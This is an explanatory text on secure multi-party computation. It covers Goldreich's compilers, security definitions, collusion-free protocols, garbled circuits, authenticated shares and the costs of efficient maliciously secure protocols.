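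The pieces come from a secret-sharing scheme by Adi Shamir. With three parties, any two should be able to recover a secret bit, and one alone should learn nothing. The scheme works modulo the smallest prime above the number of parties, which here is 5. To share the bit 1, Bob picks a random slope, say 2, and uses the line 1 + 2z. Alice gets its value at z = 1, which is 3. Bob keeps the value at z = 2, which is 0, and Carol gets the value at z = 3, which is 2. Alice and Carol can find the only line through their two points and read off its value at z = 0, which is Bob's bit. Alice alone has only 3, which fits the bit 1 with slope 2 just as well as the bit 0 with slope 3. Larger groups use polynomials of higher degree. With m parties, recovering the bit takes m/2 pieces, rounded up.

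A cheating Bob could hand out values that do not lie on one line, so that different pairs of parties would recover different secrets. To prevent this, the parties use *verifiable* secret sharing. Each party receives commitments to all the shares, along with its own share and the opening for that share's commitment. Goldreich constructed this by applying the first compiler to the obvious protocol, in which the dealer computes the shares and sends them out. The compiler's proofs force the dealer to compute the shares correctly. If the parties later pool their shares, they can check each one against its commitment and throw out any that are false.

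After the sharing phase, the parties run the protocol with a proof for every message, as before, but the proofs now refer to the commitments from that phase. What happens after an abort depends on when it occurs.

- If Bob aborts before he has finished sharing, the others assign him a default input and a default tape.
- If he aborts later, they post their shares of his input and tape and recover both.

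In either case, the others then know everything that determines Bob's remaining messages. Each of them can compute these messages alone, and the run continues as if he were still there. Bob can therefore no longer stop the others from getting the result, but if he aborts after the sharing phase, they learn his input. The same happens to an honest party whose connection breaks after that phase.

The second compiler has no coin-generation phase, and parties may deposit any tape they like. This is safe because the first compiler has already made the protocol secure against parties that choose their own tapes. The tape is also much longer than before, since it includes the randomness for the encryption, commitments and proofs that the first compiler added. Goldreich notes that stacking the compilers is wasteful, because the parties enforce the rules of the original protocol twice, and that one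 could omit some of the repeated steps.

Secret sharing cannot do the same for Alice and Bob on their own. If one share were enough to recover a secret, each could read the other's input immediately, and if both shares were needed, either could prevent recovery by leaving.

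## What the compiled protocol guarantees and what it leaves open

Goldreich describes what Bob can still do to Alice after compilation by comparing him with a much tamer Bob who takes part in the original protocol, which has no commitments or proofs. The theorem states that the tamer Bob can achieve anything a malicious Bob can achieve by attacking the compiled protocol.

### The theorem

Goldreich calls the tamer Bob's behaviour augmented semi-honest and defines it by four rules.

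- Before the run, Bob looks at his input and either stays out or enters with any input of the same length. He cannot change it afterwards.
- He draws his random tape uniformly, as the protocol prescribes.
- At each step, he either sends the prescribed message or aborts. His decision may depend on everything he has seen so far.
- At the end, he outputs anything he can compute from what he has seen.

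An ordinary semi-honest party can neither swap its input nor quit.

Let Π be the original protocol and Π′ the compiled one. Let REAL(Π′, M; x, y) be the joint output of an honest Alice with input x and a malicious program M that plays Bob with input y. Then for every efficient M there is an efficient augmented semi-honest program S such that

REAL(Π, S; x, y) ≈ REAL(Π′, M; x, y)

for all x and y of equal length, where ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Because the outputs are joint, the statement covers what Bob learns as well as the result Alice ends up with. The same holds with the roles reversed.

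### How the proof works

The proof builds S from M. S takes part in a run of Π with the real Alice. S also runs M internally, playing Alice in the compiled protocol.

1. S does not know Alice's input, so it commits to zeros in her name. When M commits to an input and proves that it knows the opening, S extracts that input, y′, and enters Π with it.
2. S draws a random tape r for Π and steers the coin tosses with M so that they produce exactly r.
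3. Whenever the real Alice sends a message, S passes it on to M with a simulated proof.
4. When it is Bob's turn, S computes the one message that Π allows, given y′, r and Alice's messages so far. If M sends this message with a valid proof, S sends it to Alice. If M sends anything else, its statement is false and its proof fails, except with negligible probability. S then aborts, just as Alice would have done in the compiled protocol.
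5. At the end, S outputs whatever M outputs.

In step 3, S usually simulates a proof of a false statement, because Alice's message comes from her real input while the commitments contain zeros. Zero knowledge guarantees good simulations only for true statements, but the simulation still works here because the commitments are hiding. S simulates the proof without a witness, so it never uses the openings. If M could detect a difference, it could therefore distinguish commitments to zeros from commitments to Alice's real input.

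If M waits for Alice's share of the merger result and then tries to flip Bob's share, S has already seen Alice's share when it aborts. Bob still learns that Alice said yes, but Alice receives a failure symbol rather than a false answer.

### Obedience without safety

The theorem holds for every two-party protocol Π, including those that don't keep inputs private. Suppose Alice and Bob compute the AND of their yes-or-no answers by sending them to each other. After compilation, each also proves that the bit they sent is the one they committed to. Bob still learns that Alice answered yes when his own answer is no, which the AND alone would not reveal.

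The compiler ensures that the parties follow Π, but Π itself must be safe. (Likewise, a proof that an AI planner followed an approved procedure would show that it acted safely only if the procedure was safe.) Π must also be safe for every input a cheater might choose, including those no ordinary user would enter. Suppose a database protocol is safe for record numbers from 1 to 1,000, but Alice's program responds to the number 0 by sending the whole table. A cheating Bob can commit to 0 and then truthfully prove that he followed every rule. The usual definition of semi-honest security excludes such a protocol because it requires a good simulation for every pair of inputs, but a designer who checks only the plausible ones may miss the problem.

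### From augmented semi-honest behaviour to a trusted party

The theorem compares the compiled protocol with the original one, but Alice wants to know how her protocol compares with a trusted mediator. Goldreich therefore shows in a second step that an augmented semi-honest Bob can do no more in the original protocol than a cheater can in the ideal world, where the parties use such a mediator.

Swapping the input causes no difficulty, since Bob can lie to a mediator too. Aborting is harder to reproduce with a mediator, because it matters what Bob knows when he quits. In Goldreich's two-party ideal world, the trusted party answers one party first, and only that party can stop it before it answers the other. A cheater can therefore quit knowing nothing about the result or, if it is answered first, knowing all of it.

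The circuit protocol fits this pattern because the parties learn nothing about the result until they exchange their output shares at the end. Goldreich expresses this with a two-stage simulator. The first stage fakes everything a party sees before its last incoming message, using only that party's input. The second stage gets the result and fakes the last message. In the merger, Bob held the share 0 before Alice sent hers. If the result is 1, the second stage must make her message 1 ⊕ 0 = 1.

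Suppose Alice has to send her output share first, so Bob gets his output first. The ideal-world cheater runs the augmented semi-honest Bob as a subroutine.

1. It finds out which input he would enter with, and shows him the first stage's fake messages.
2. If he aborts, it aborts too, before it has contacted the trusted party. Otherwise, it sends the trusted party his input and receives the result.
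3. It uses the second stage to compute Alice's last message and shows it to him.
4. If he aborts now, it stops the trusted party before Alice gets her answer. Otherwise, it lets the answer through.

If Alice is the cheater, she has to send her share before she learns anything about the result. Bob already has his result by the time his share reaches her, so she can no longer keep it from him.

Some protocols that are secure against semi-honest parties fail at this step. Suppose the result is ten bits long and Alice and Bob exchange their shares one bit at a time. Anyone who follows the rules to the end learns the result and nothing else. But Alice could quit after five bits, knowing half of the result, and leave Bob with a failure symbol. In the ideal world, she gets nothing until Bob has the whole result, so no ideal-world cheater can reproduce this. Goldreich therefore proves the second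 step only for protocols with two-stage simulators.

Together, the two steps give the main two-party result. If trapdoor permutations exist (with the extra condition on the random bits used for drawing numbers), Alice and Bob can compute any function as securely as they could through a mediator whom a cheater can stop early.

### Why resisting cheaters may not protect against the honest

Under the standard definitions, a protocol that is secure against malicious parties is not guaranteed to be secure against semi-honest ones, even though semi-honest parties can do less. Hazay and Lindell (2010) explain in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* that this is because only malicious parties are free to choose their inputs.

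Suppose Alice has a bit x, Bob has a bit y, and only Bob should learn x OR y. In the simplest protocol, Alice sends x to Bob, and he computes x OR y.

This protocol is secure against a malicious Bob. The simulator sends the trusted party 0 as Bob's input, whatever his real bit is. The trusted party returns x OR 0, which is x, and the simulator gives this to Bob as Alice's message, which is identical to the one he would receive in the real protocol. A malicious Alice cannot do any damage either, because she can only choose which bit to send, and she could choose any bit in the ideal world too.

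But the protocol is not secure against a semi-honest Bob. When y is 1, the result is 1 whatever Alice's bit x is. The simulator for a semi-honest party must produce a message equal to x from Bob's actual input and output, which are both 1 here. It may not change Bob's input to 0 to find out x, so it can only guess.

If Bob truthfully enters 1, he therefore sees a bit that a mediator would have kept from him. The malicious definition allows this because a lying Bob could have got the same bit from the mediator. The definition doesn't protect anything that a party could learn by lying about its input, even when that party tells the truth. Wullschleger makes the same point with AND in *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* and calls it the asymmetric dating problem. Alice tells Bob whether she is interested, and he learns this even if he is not interested in her.

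This argument requires that Alice get no result. If she were also supposed to learn x OR y, entering 0 for Bob could change her result from 1 to 0, so her answer would differ between the two worlds.

Hazay and Lindell resolve the anomaly by allowing a semi-honest party to change its input, as Goldreich's augmented model also does. Wullschleger considers a different change, in which the real party keeps its input but the simulator may use any input. Every protocol secure in the malicious or semi-honest sense also meets this weaker definition. But a protocol that meets it is not always safe to use inside a larger one, because the larger protocol may require Bob to enter a particular bit while the simulator for the smaller one works only if it enters the other. Wullschleger still finds the definition useful for impossibility results, because a task that no protocol can achieve under it is also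 impossible under the two stronger ones.

Oblivious transfer, the building block of the circuit protocol, does not have this problem. *On the Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Secure Function Evaluation* (2012) includes a proof that if such a protocol offers a choice of n values and is secure against malicious parties with error ε, it is secure against semi-honest parties with error at most (2n + 1)ε, or 5ε for two values. The simulator can rarely change the input, because it could not produce the right output if it did. If Bob wants s₀ and the simulator requests s₁, it has no way to determine s₀. But with OR, it can enter 0, obtain x and still compute Bob's correct output.

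### Inputs, aborts and results

A cheating party can choose its input, so the guarantee cannot depend on that input being true. The textbook chapter *Defining Multi-Party Computation* therefore gives malicious parties no input of their own in the real world.

A cheater who can choose his input learns more if he can run the protocol repeatedly. Suppose Bob can ask as often as he likes whether Alice's secret price is above a number of his choice. He can find her price among a million possibilities in 20 runs by halving the range each time. Every run is secure, and a mediator who answered the same 20 questions would reveal just as much, so Alice has to limit the number of questions herself.

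Aborting deprives the honest party of output fairness, the property that if the cheaters get a result, everyone does. *Defining Multi-Party Computation* notes that some functions cannot be computed fairly, so typical protocols provide only "security with abort". An abort can hurt Alice even if she is willing to start again. Suppose she and Bob toss a joint coin, and Bob, who sees the result first and wants a 1, quits whenever it comes up 0. If Alice restarts each time, they will finish after two runs on average, and the final result will always be 1. She can prevent this by refusing to restart, but then a broken connection also ends the toss for good.

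The protocol also does not control what happens to the result. Bob can publish it, use it to make an offer to Alice's competitor, or tell his own board that the answer was no when it was yes. Goldreich's ideal world allows this too, since a cheater there may replace its output with anything it can compute from what it knows. The protocol guarantees a correct result only to the honest parties, not to anyone who hears about it from Bob.

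### Hidden messages

With three or more parties, cheaters can also use the protocol to send each other secret messages. Suppose Bob wants to pass ten bits to Carol during a run in which everyone sees every message. When he commits to an input bit, he tries random strings until the commitment begins with those ten bits. This takes about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With 100 input bits, he can send Carol 1,000 hidden bits in about 100,000 attempts, which a computer can make quickly.

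The proofs do not prevent Bob from hiding bits in his commitments through his choice of randomness. He has to show that his commitment has an opening, and it does. If he first encrypts the bits with a key he shares with Carol, they look random, so his commitments look like anyone else's. The compiler does stop him from hiding anything in his choice of random tape for Π, because coin generation fixes the tape. But it also adds many commitments and proofs, and Bob still chooses the randomness inside his own.

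The security theorem still holds when cheaters exchange hidden messages, because the usual definitions already treat all the cheaters as a single adversary who can share information freely. In poker, however, two players who secretly tell each other their cards gain a large and illegal advantage, and bidders in an auction can fix the price in a similar way.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, set out to remove this channel. In their ideal game, every player sits in a "Faraday cage" and can communicate only with the trusted dealer. In the real version, they use all the randomness before the game starts. This gets around two known results that seemed to make a real version impossible: no one can detect hidden messages in a protocol with even a little randomness, and no protocol can be secure without randomness.

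In the first of the two phases, the players generate all the random values they will need. They can hide messages in these values, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can only share what they could have told each other before the game. The second phase, in which they play the game, is deterministic, so the honest players will accept exactly one message for each move a player might make.

Each message in the second phase needs a proof, and an ordinary zero-knowledge proof would bring the randomness back. Lepinski and colleagues therefore use *unique* zero-knowledge proofs. The prover has a secret key, and for a true statement with only one witness, the verifier will accept only one proof. But anyone who knows the prover's key can read the witness out of the proof, so if Bob told Carol his key in advance, she could learn his secrets from every proof he gave.

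So Bob must not be able to predict his own key. As the last step of the first phase, each player writes a random string for every other player and seals it in a physical envelope. All the envelopes must be on the table before anyone receives one, so that no one can pass on what they read in the envelopes they receive through the ones they send. Bob's key depends on all the strings he receives. If even one of them comes from an honest player, Carol cannot know his key, and by the time Bob learns it, he has no way to tell her.

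The method works for finite games in which everyone sees each player's moves. Lepinski and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary, and that some games have no collusion-free protocol without the envelopes. Ordinary poker qualifies because everyone can see which of the five cards in a hand a player exchanges. A variant in which the others learn only how many cards a player exchanges has no collusion-free protocol. Players can still signal by coughing, winking or delaying their messages, since the method closes only the channel that the protocol itself creates.

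A reverse firewall deals with the same problem when the leak comes from a party's own equipment. It is a separate machine between the party and the network that replaces the randomness in outgoing messages without knowing the party's secrets. With suitable commitments, for example, it can combine Alice's commitment with a fresh commitment to 0. This keeps the committed value the same but removes any pattern that her device had hidden in the commitment. Her opening then no longer matches the commitment the others receive, so the firewall must also be able to adapt her proofs. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen (2020) built such firewalls for multi-party protocols with malicious participants. The firewalls protect someone whose device may have been tampered with. A player who wants to collude would want to unplug his own firewall, so it helps against him only if someone else controls it.

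### Overlapping runs

The theorem concerns a single run, but it extends to consecutive runs because, as Wullschleger recounts, protocols that meet simulation-based definitions of this kind remain secure when run in sequence. These protocols can become insecure when runs overlap in time.

Suppose Alice and Carol each agree to a merger run with Bob at the same time. Bob passes Alice's messages to Carol as if they were his own, and Carol's to Alice. When Carol challenges him to prove he knows what is in his commitment, he sends her challenge to Alice and returns Alice's answer. Both runs finish without a failed proof, and both women receive the AND of Alice's and Carol's answers, although each believes she was dealing with Bob. If each run had used a mediator, Bob would have had to choose his own answers without knowing Alice's or Carol's, so he could not have copied them.

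The proof of knowledge does not stop him, because extracting the secret requires rewinding whoever supplies the answers. Alice is supplying them from another run, and nobody can rewind her.

Even without such an attack, the security proof can fail, because the simulator for a zero-knowledge proof has to rewind the verifier. A malicious verifier can start 40 proofs and arrange the messages so that the second proof takes place entirely between the prover's commitments and the verifier's question in the first, the third takes place inside the second in the same way, and so on. Each time the simulator rewinds the first proof, it has to simulate all the others again, because the verifier may now ask different questions. If each proof takes two attempts, 40 nested proofs take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. That is too many for the security proof to work, although the protocol may still be safe.

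A stronger definition, universal composability, requires a protocol to stay secure whatever else is running at the same time. The simulator then cannot use rewinding to extract Bob's committed value. If it could extract the value just by interacting with him, a dishonest Alice could do the same, and the commitment would hide nothing. Wullschleger cites a proof by Canetti and Fischlin that universally composable commitments are impossible for two parties without outside help. Since one can build commitments from oblivious transfer, universally composable oblivious transfer against malicious parties is also impossible.

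Canetti, Lindell, Ostrovsky and Sahai (2002) repaired the compiler with a common reference string, which is a random string that a trusted source publishes before any run begins. Suppose the string contains a public encryption key whose secret key nobody knows, and Bob commits to a value by encrypting it under that key. In the security proof, the simulator generates the string itself and keeps the secret key, so it can decrypt Bob's commitment. A real Alice doesn't choose the string and lacks the secret key, so the commitment still hides Bob's value from her. Each commitment must also be tied to its sender and its run, or Bob could still pass off Alice's commitment as his own.

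The rest of the compiler has the same structure, but a single tool now has to handle both commitments and proofs. If the designer treats a commitment as an ideal sealed box, there is no string c for Bob to prove anything about, so the new tool both stores values and confirms statements about them. As in Goldreich's version, a malicious party can then do no more than a party that chooses its own input and then follows the rules.

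In exchange, the parties have to trust whoever publishes the string. A publisher who secretly kept the decryption key could read every commitment made with the string, as the simulator does.

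## What the proofs cost, and how later protocols pay less

In Goldreich's two-party compiler, most of the work has nothing to do with the function that Alice and Bob want to compute. Suppose Bob needs a 256-bit random tape. If each commitment uses 128 random bits, every tape bit takes 129 coin tosses with one proof each, plus a final proof. Bob's whole tape therefore takes 256 × 130 = 33,280 proofs before he sends his first message of the original protocol Π.

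If each of these proofs repeats the three-colouring proof 20,000 times on a graph with only 1,000 edges, Bob's tape needs about 666 million repetitions. *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017) reports that a round of communication takes at least half a millisecond even on a local network, so the tape would take almost four days. A graph for a real commitment would have far more than 1,000 edges. The tape is also short, and drawing just one number for an oblivious transfer with a 2,048-bit modulus would take 2,048 × 130 = 266,240 proofs.

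Goldreich calls general results like this one "mere claims of plausibility", advises against using them in practice and sees little point in optimizing them. He chose a modular construction because it is easier to explain and to prove secure. For practical work, he recommends looking at the specific task. For example, threshold cryptography, in which several parties must cooperate to use a secret key, is a special case of secure computation, but he thinks it still deserves its own protocols.

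An easy way to reduce the number of proofs is to use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Naor and Nissim (2018), in *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation*, use this to supply a protocol's random bits while communicating only the seed. With a 128-bit seed, Bob would need 128 × 130 = 16,640 proofs however long his tape was, but every later proof would also have to cover the generator's steps.

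The proofs make Alice and Bob wait for more replies (rounds), send more bits (communication) and do more computing. Alice and Bob also have to prove statements about the inner steps of their cryptographic tools, which cryptographers call non-black-box use. Non-black-box use makes all three increases larger, and many of the later protocols exist mainly to avoid it.

### Proving every step of a cipher

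A protocol makes black-box use of a cipher if the parties only feed it inputs and use its outputs, so they could switch to another cipher without changing anything else. Semi-honest protocols usually work like this. The compiler does not, because Bob has to prove that he computed each message correctly, and if he encrypted something to compute it, the proof must cover every step of the encryption.

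AES, the most widely used cipher, gives an idea of the size of such a statement. A processor can encrypt a block of 128 bits with it in well under a microsecond. Written out as a circuit, the same encryption has about 34,000 gates, by the count of Nielsen, Nordholt and colleagues (2011), and the proof has to establish that all of them are right. In the many-party compiler, the parties encrypt every private message so that they can broadcast it, so they pay this price each time. (An AI planner would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the statement would include every arithmetic step of its neural network.)

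The problem is worst in protocols that consist mostly of encryption. The main example is Yao's garbled circuit, which most fast two-party protocols rely on. Alice, the garbler, prepares an encrypted version of the whole circuit, and Bob evaluates it.

1. For each wire, Alice picks two random strings called labels, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. For each gate, she makes a table with four rows, one for each combination of input bits. Each row contains the correct output label, encrypted under the two matching input labels. She shuffles the rows.
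3. She sends Bob the tables and the labels for her own input bits. Bob gets the labels for his bits by oblivious transfer, so Alice does not learn his input.
4. At each gate, Bob holds one label per input wire, which lets him decrypt exactly one row. This gives him a label for the next gate. He doesn't know which bits the labels stand for until he reaches the output wires, whose labels Alice has explained to him.

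In the usual test of such protocols, Alice has an AES key, Bob has a block of data, and they compute the encrypted block. If each of the four rows in a gate's table takes two encryptions, the circuit's 34,000 gates take 272,000 encryptions. If Alice uses AES for these too and has to prove that she made no mistake, the statement she proves contains 272,000 copies of a 34,000-gate circuit, or over nine billion gates. Newer garbling methods need no table for XOR gates and take much less computation, but each remaining encryption still adds all of its gates to the proof.

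A cipher with suitable algebra can shorten the statement. In 2007 Stanisław Jarecki and Vitaly Shmatikov built garbled circuits from a public-key cipher whose structure allows short proofs that a gate is correct. But the parties then need several public-key operations for each gate, which are far slower than AES. Wang and Katz's group expected this protocol to perform much worse in practice than their own, although the number of bits it sends grows at a similar rate.

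### Fewer rounds and fewer bits

When Alice and Bob compute on shares, they must finish one AND gate before starting another that uses its result. The number of rounds therefore grows with the depth of the circuit, which is the length of the longest chain of gates that depend on one another. For AES, the depth is about 50. Wang and colleagues conclude that at half a millisecond per round, any such protocol takes at least 25 milliseconds on a local network, however fast the computers are. The delay is much longer over the internet.

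With a garbled circuit, Alice sends all the tables at once, so the number of rounds does not depend on the function. The original compiler loses this advantage because it tosses its coins one after another. In 2001 Lindell showed how two parties can toss any polynomial number of coins in parallel in a constant number of rounds, even if one of them is malicious. He used this to build constant-round protocols for every two-party function.

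In 2003, Jonathan Katz, Rafail Ostrovsky and Adam Smith reduced the number of rounds needed when there are many parties and all but one may be cheating. Until then, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of parties, even with a broadcast channel. In their first protocol, it grows with the logarithm of the number of parties, so squaring the number of parties only doubles the number of rounds. Their second protocol needs a constant number of rounds, but relies on stronger assumptions and on zero-knowledge proofs whose simulator uses the verifier's code instead of just running the verifier.

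Reducing communication is a different problem, because a circuit is the wrong starting point for some functions. In Naor and Nissim's example, Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the numbers from 1 to n and want the median of the combined collection. Without privacy, they can find it by exchanging a number of bits proportional to log n, which is about 20 when n = 1,000,000. A circuit takes both inputs in full, and a garbled circuit needs an oblivious transfer for each of Bob's input bits, which here means a million transfers. Naor and Nissim instead make the efficient exchange itself secure, which keeps the communication polynomial in log n and the security parameter.

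Their method is for semi-honest parties, and the standard compiler would undo its savings in communication. If Alice committed to her million input bits one at a time, with 128 random bits in each commitment, she would send well over 100 million bits to protect a conversation of a few dozen bits. The proofs would add more, since their length depends on how much each party computes locally as well as on how much it sends. Naor and Nissim therefore adjust the compiler to preserve the method's low communication. This requires commitments shorter than the committed data, and succinct proofs, which are much shorter than the computation they cover.

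### Checking without opening the cipher

None of these improvements avoids non-black-box use, because the parties still prove statements about the code of their cryptographic tools. For almost twenty years, every known protocol for arbitrary functions that tolerated malicious parties without an honest majority required such proofs. In 2006, Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz, Lindell and Erez Petrank showed that they are unnecessary. Their protocols use a trapdoor permutation (or a suitable public-key cipher) only as a black box, so the number of bits the parties send does not depend on how complicated the permutation is to compute. The computing time grows only in proportion to the time needed to evaluate it once.

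In a common practical method, Alice garbles many copies of the circuit, opens a random selection for Bob to check, and lets him evaluate the rest. To limit a cheater's chance of success to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, the first thoroughly analysed protocol of this kind needed 680 copies. The protocol in *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation in the Single-Execution Setting*, by Wang, Malozemoff and Katz, needs 40. The paper also lists published times for one AES encryption with malicious security, which fell from 1,114 seconds in 2009 to 65 milliseconds with its own protocol, though much of the hardware differs.

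Ishai, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai published a more general black-box compiler in 2008. It combines two weaker protocols into one that resists malicious parties. The outer protocol is designed for many servers and tolerates cheating as long as most of them are honest. These servers are virtual, and Alice and Bob jointly simulate each one using an inner protocol that is secure only against semi-honest parties.

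Alice and Bob each secretly watch a few servers to check that the other is following the protocol. Say there are 100 servers and Bob watches ten. Before the run, he uses oblivious transfer to get the keys that let him see everything Alice feeds into those ten, including her random bits, without her learning which ones he chose. He recomputes her messages and stops if one is wrong. If she cheats at 30 servers, he misses all 30 with a probability of about 2 per cent, which becomes negligible with larger numbers of servers. If she cheats at only a few, he may well miss it, but the outer protocol tolerates a few corrupt servers. It also keeps the inputs private from anyone who sees only a few servers, so Bob's watching doesn't reveal Alice's input.

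Bob checks Alice by running the code himself, so neither has to prove anything about a cipher. The compiler's asymptotic efficiency is excellent, but by 2017 nobody had implemented it, and Wang, Ranellucci and Katz thought it would be quite difficult to implement and its actual running time was unclear.

*Actively secure garbled circuits with constant communication overhead in the plain model*, by Hazay, Ishai and Venkitasubramaniam, later achieved the same communication goal in a constant number of rounds. Their protocol sends at most a constant factor more data than Yao's semi-honest one, while the factor for the best earlier black-box protocol of this kind grew with a power of a logarithm. It needs no common reference string and uses oblivious transfer and a pseudorandom generator only as black boxes.

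### Tags on shares

Alice can also protect herself against a flipped share by giving each share a tag that Bob cannot forge. This takes very little work during the run. Alice holds a secret random string Δ that stays the same throughout, and a fresh random string K for each bit b that Bob holds. Bob holds b and the tag

M = K ⊕ b·Δ,

where b·Δ is Δ if b is 1 and all zeros if b is 0. When Bob reveals b, he also sends M, and Alice checks the equation. She doesn't learn anything about b before that, and Bob's tag tells him nothing about Δ. Alice's shares have tags too, with Bob holding the keys.

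If the strings are four bits long, Δ could be 1011 and K could be 0110. In the merger, Bob's share of the result was 0, so his tag is 0110. To pass his share off as a 1, he would need the tag 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101. He does not know Δ, so his chance of guessing that tag is 1 in 16. With 40 bits, the chance is about one in a trillion.

XOR gates still require no communication, because Alice and Bob can each update their keys and tags locally. Suppose Bob has a second bit, 1, with the key 0011 and the tag 0011 ⊕ 1011 = 1000. The exclusive-or of his two bits is 1. He combines his tags into 0110 ⊕ 1000 = 1110, and Alice combines her keys into 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101. Since 0101 ⊕ 1011 = 1110, Bob now has a valid tag for the new bit.

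For AND gates, the parties can use a trick by Donald Beaver. Before they know their inputs, they prepare tagged shares of two random bits, p and q, and of their product t = p ∧ q. When they later need x ∧ y for two wires of the circuit, they open d = x ⊕ p and e = y ⊕ q, with tags. These two bits reveal nothing about x and y, because p and q are random and nobody knows them. The result is

x ∧ y = t ⊕ (d ∧ q) ⊕ (e ∧ p) ⊕ (d ∧ e).

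Both parties know d and e, so the formula contains only XORs of shared bits and known constants. Each party can therefore compute a share of the result, with a valid tag, without further messages. For example, if x = y = 1, p = 0 and q = 1, then t = 0, d = 1 and e = 0, and the formula gives 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1.

The parties therefore do the computationally heavy cryptography when they prepare the random triples, which can be long before the run. While preparing them, they still have to make sure the triples are correct. After that, no one has to prove that a message follows Π, because a message that deviates has the wrong tag.

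Nielsen and colleagues added such tags to the shares of the 1987 protocol. Their implementation took 64 seconds for one AES encryption but less than 3 seconds per encryption in a batch of 27, since the parties do much of the work only once, during set-up. For large circuits, it processed more than 20,000 gates per second. However, the number of rounds still grows with the depth of the circuit, and every shared bit has a tag dozens of times longer than the bit itself.

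### One authenticated garbled circuit

Garbled circuits solve the problem of too many rounds, but Alice can still cheat by garbling a different function or corrupting a single row of a gate's table. Bob is easy to control because he can use only the labels he has decrypted.

Suppose the circuit is just the merger's AND gate and Alice's answer is no. She should learn nothing about Bob's answer. But she corrupts the row for "Alice no, Bob yes" and leaves the others intact. If Bob stops with an error or complains, she learns that he said yes, and if he finishes, she learns that he said no. Wang and colleagues call this a selective-failure attack.

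In their protocol, every wire has a random mask bit λ, which Alice and Bob hold in shares so that neither knows it. Bob sees only x ⊕ λ, the real bit combined with the mask, and uses this to choose the row. If Alice spoils a row and Bob stops, she learns which masked bits he saw, but she learns nothing about the real bits because she doesn't know the masks.

Whoever made the whole table would learn the masks, so Alice and Bob each hold a share of it. Alice then sends her share to Bob, who combines it with his own. A tag protects her share of the masked output bit in each row, so she can't turn an AND gate into another gate by flipping that share. The labels need no tags because, if Alice corrupts one, whether Bob stops doesn't depend on his input.

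Alice therefore never has to prove that she encrypted anything correctly. The parties need one garbled circuit instead of 40, and only a few rounds once the preparation is done. The preparation that depends on the function takes about twice as much work as Yao's semi-honest protocol, and the part after the inputs are known takes almost the same amount as Yao's. The parties must also do extra work earlier to prepare tagged random bits and triples.

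Later protocols send less data. In *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare several of them with "half-gates", a standard semi-honest garbling method that sends 256 bits per AND gate at the usual key length of 128 bits. Two earlier authenticated protocols sent 1,038 and 581 bits per AND gate, and one of their own sends 300, which is 17 per cent more than half-gates. In another of their protocols, both parties garble a circuit, evaluate each other's and compare the value on every wire. This takes 522 bits in total but only 261 in each direction. Many wired connections can carry data in both directions at full speed, and on these the protocol takes hardly longer than half-gates, which sends its 256 bits one way.

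A newer semi-honest method needs only 192 bits per AND gate, and Cui and colleagues knew of no authenticated version of it. Their own protocol needs 300 bits, which is 56 per cent more.

### Proofs return

Researchers had long treated the 1987 method as a result for theorists, but proof systems have since improved. In *Is the Classical GMW Paradigm Practical?*, Abascal, Faghihi Sereshgi and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first implemented two-party protocol for malicious parties that follows the method. They start with Yao's garbled circuit. Alice garbles the circuit once and proves that she did so correctly with a variant of the Ligero proof system, whose proofs grow more slowly than the computation being proved. Bob therefore does not have to check dozens of garbled copies.

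The proof about the garbled circuit does not depend on anyone's input. Alice can publish the circuit and the proof while Bob is offline, even before she knows who he is. Bob can likewise post the opening messages of his oblivious transfers, which act as an encryption of his input. Alice then needs to send only one reply, containing her side of the transfers and a short proof that the labels in it belong to the published circuit. The work at this stage depends mostly on the length of the inputs and much less on the size of the circuit.

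A naive version of the second proof would have to cover the code of the oblivious transfer. The main variant avoids this with what Faghihi Sereshgi, in *Efficient secure two-party computation secure against active adversary using Yao's Garbled Circuit*, calls certified oblivious transfer. Its interactive form works roughly as follows.

1. Alice commits to both labels for each of Bob's input wires and enters the labels into ordinary oblivious transfers. Bob receives one from each pair.
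2. Bob picks a random key for a fingerprint function and sends it to her.
3. Alice returns the fingerprints of all the labels. She proves that she computed them from the committed labels and that those labels fit the garbled circuit.
4. Bob computes the fingerprints of the labels he received and compares them with hers.

If Alice put a wrong label into a transfer, its fingerprint will almost certainly be wrong too. The proof concerns only the labels, commitments and fingerprints, so the parties can treat the transfer as a black box. They can save rounds by replacing Bob's random choice with a hash of Alice's earlier messages.

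Alice could still spoil one label of a pair and watch whether Bob complains, as in the selective-failure attack. Bob protects his input by encoding it. In the simplest encoding, he replaces each input bit with 40 random bits whose exclusive-or is the real bit, and the circuit recombines them. If Alice spoils a single label, she learns only about a random bit. To learn the real bit, she would have to spoil a label for all 40, and Bob would almost certainly notice. Better encodings give the same protection with far fewer extra bits.

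The protocol still makes non-black-box use of the pseudorandom generator, because Alice has to prove that she used it correctly in every garbled gate. A simpler variant also makes non-black-box use of the oblivious transfer. This makes the later proof longer, but Bob can reuse his posted message in several computations.

Opinions differ on whether this is practical. In his slides, Faghihi Sereshgi claims the lowest communication of any two-party protocol at the time and competitive computation. Three years later, Cui and colleagues cited the implementation but wrote that the compiler's non-black-box use of the garbling method entails "prohibitive overhead". Much of this disagreement may come from whether one measures communication or computation. A succinct proof adds little to the amount of data sent, since the garbled circuit is much longer, but Alice still has to process every step of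 the generator to make the proof. This may not matter for a garbled circuit that she can prepare overnight, but it does if Bob needs an immediate answer to a new kind of question.

### When the verifiers hold the statement between them

In the original compiler, Alice has to know the statement Bob proves, so he sends her commitments to all his secret data. In many protocols with three or more parties, these commitments are unnecessary because the other parties already hold shares of the data. In 2019, Dan Boneh, Elette Boyle, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, Niv Gilboa and Ishai introduced proofs for this situation. Alice and Carol jointly hold the statement, although neither can read it, and Bob gives each of them a share of his proof.

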